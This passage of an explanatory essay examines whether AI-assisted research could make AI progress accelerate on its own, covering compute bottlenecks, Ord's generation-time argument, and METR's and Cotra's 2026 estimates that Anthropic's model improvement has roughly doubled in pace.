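For the return to research, the paper uses rough estimates that both efficiency and effort tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1. For the response of capability, it uses Epoch AI's index, which rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e. So the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort for every extra point on the index. (Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.)

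There is hardly any evidence on the remaining quantity, the response of research effort. The paper's rough check uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when any benefit was uncertain, which gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent a point. The researchers consider this estimate too high, and even so it is below the threshold. But it is an average over a period in which the benefit was probably growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

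Such an acceleration might also be brief. Suppose an AI system runs two kinds of software, each using half of its computation at first, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that kind 100 times more efficient makes the whole system only 1.98 times more efficient. The other kind still needs as much computation as before, so progress stalls until AI can improve it as well.

Compute can set a similar limit. In the extreme model mentioned earlier, capability is

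C = min(A, T) · T

where C is now capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until someone provides more compute.

The usual model is C = A·T. The two equations are identical as long as A stays below T, so they fit the past equally well. Better curve-fitting could not distinguish them, but researchers might be able to by holding training compute fixed and checking whether newer algorithms still help. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled comparisons of this type and found that much of the gain depended on scale.

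### How long a round of improvement takes

The research equation treats progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Somebody has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that earlier models neglected it.

In Fermi's reactor, the neutron count doubled every two minutes because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given the same multiplication factor of 1.0006 per round, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each round would have been far shorter.

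Ord proves that a system which improves in rounds reaches infinite ability in finite time only if the lengths of its rounds add up to a finite total and its ability grows without limit. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so ability stays finite however large each finite improvement is. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and even a constant gain per round is enough to reach infinity. Rounds that shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not shrink fast enough, because their sum has no limit.

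In Yudkowsky's chip example, the rounds take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. If designing and manufacturing a new generation always takes at least six months, the rounds instead take 18, 9, 6, 6, 6 months and so on. After 27 months the growth is exponential again, with a doubling time of six months instead of 18.

Ord considers a similar sequence quite plausible for AI. In it, progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, becomes a faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. Some rounds, such as changes to the software around a model, take only seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. The curve in this scenario changes form several times, although the model's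 assumptions stay fixed.

Faster-than-exponential growth is also weaker evidence of an explosion than it seems. If an ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Whether a curve reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the growth rate at every higher level of ability. Measurements over a limited range cannot settle that, and Ord says this applies to his own models. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

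### Research at Anthropic since October 2025

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a trend in AI changed because its cause changed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

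The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

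A curve can show that progress has sped up but not why, so METR looked at the inputs. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

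Outsiders cannot check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Redaction had already affected what the public knew. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

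The public scores also fit another explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a smaller change of slope matched the data quite well. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts, because a larger model gives a one-off gain, while research by AI could speed up further as the AI improves.

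Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a structural model to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency and training compute. If software efficiency used to grow at a rate a and training compute at a rate c, and their combined growth rate doubles while c stays the same, software efficiency must now grow at 2a + c. That is 2 + c/a times its old rate, or 2.5 to 3 times if c is between a/2 and a. Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

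She then assumed that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster with the same compute would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she settled on about 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12 times.

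This estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Before the allowance for harder ideas, 2.5 to 4.3 times as much labour is enough if its weight is three quarters instead of one half, but 8 to 27 times as much is needed if its weight is one third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an inconclusive attempt to estimate how well labour and experimental compute can replace each other.

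Even if METR's estimate is right, a doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. AI could double the rate of progress once without accelerating it further, for example if experiments became the bottleneck. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But in an earlier METR experiment, AI agents working to speed up the training of a small language model did reach diminishing returns. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, well before people's did.

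### Whether structural models escape the argument

The argument against extrapolation applies to these models too, because their parameters are also estimated from past data. Estimates of the return to research come from years when people had almost all the ideas. Thousands of copies of one AI might coordinate better than a human team, or might all make the same mistakes, and either would change λ. A discovery that opened up a new field could make ideas easier to find for a while, which would lower β. Either change could make the research equation fitted to past data unreliable, just as the Phillips curve became unreliable when expectations changed.

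The equation's form is also an assumption. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is even slightly larger, the curve reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this sharp division comes from writing the growth of A as a power of A. If the growth is A·log A instead, A rises faster than any exponential but is always finite. Data on human research cover too small a range to rule out such alternatives.

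Structural reasoning also left the timing open. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that progress should speed up once AI does the research, which agrees with what METR reported thirteen years later, but he did not estimate when or by how much. In August 2025, METR asked people whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) at 8 per cent. A doubling of progress at one company does not settle whether that growth will triple, but it came early enough to suggest that many of those asked expected too little.

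People can test the assumptions of these models one at a time, which is their advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to show how well one replaces the other. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. AI companies could also publish the share of their research budget that goes on running AI, for which the paper found no data. If a forecast fails, such measurements can show which assumption was wrong, rather than only that something changed, which is all a failed curve shows.

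These tests would still miss some breakthroughs. A 2023 model of AI research that left out compute used while answering could have had every parameter right and still failed to predict the gain from reasoning models.
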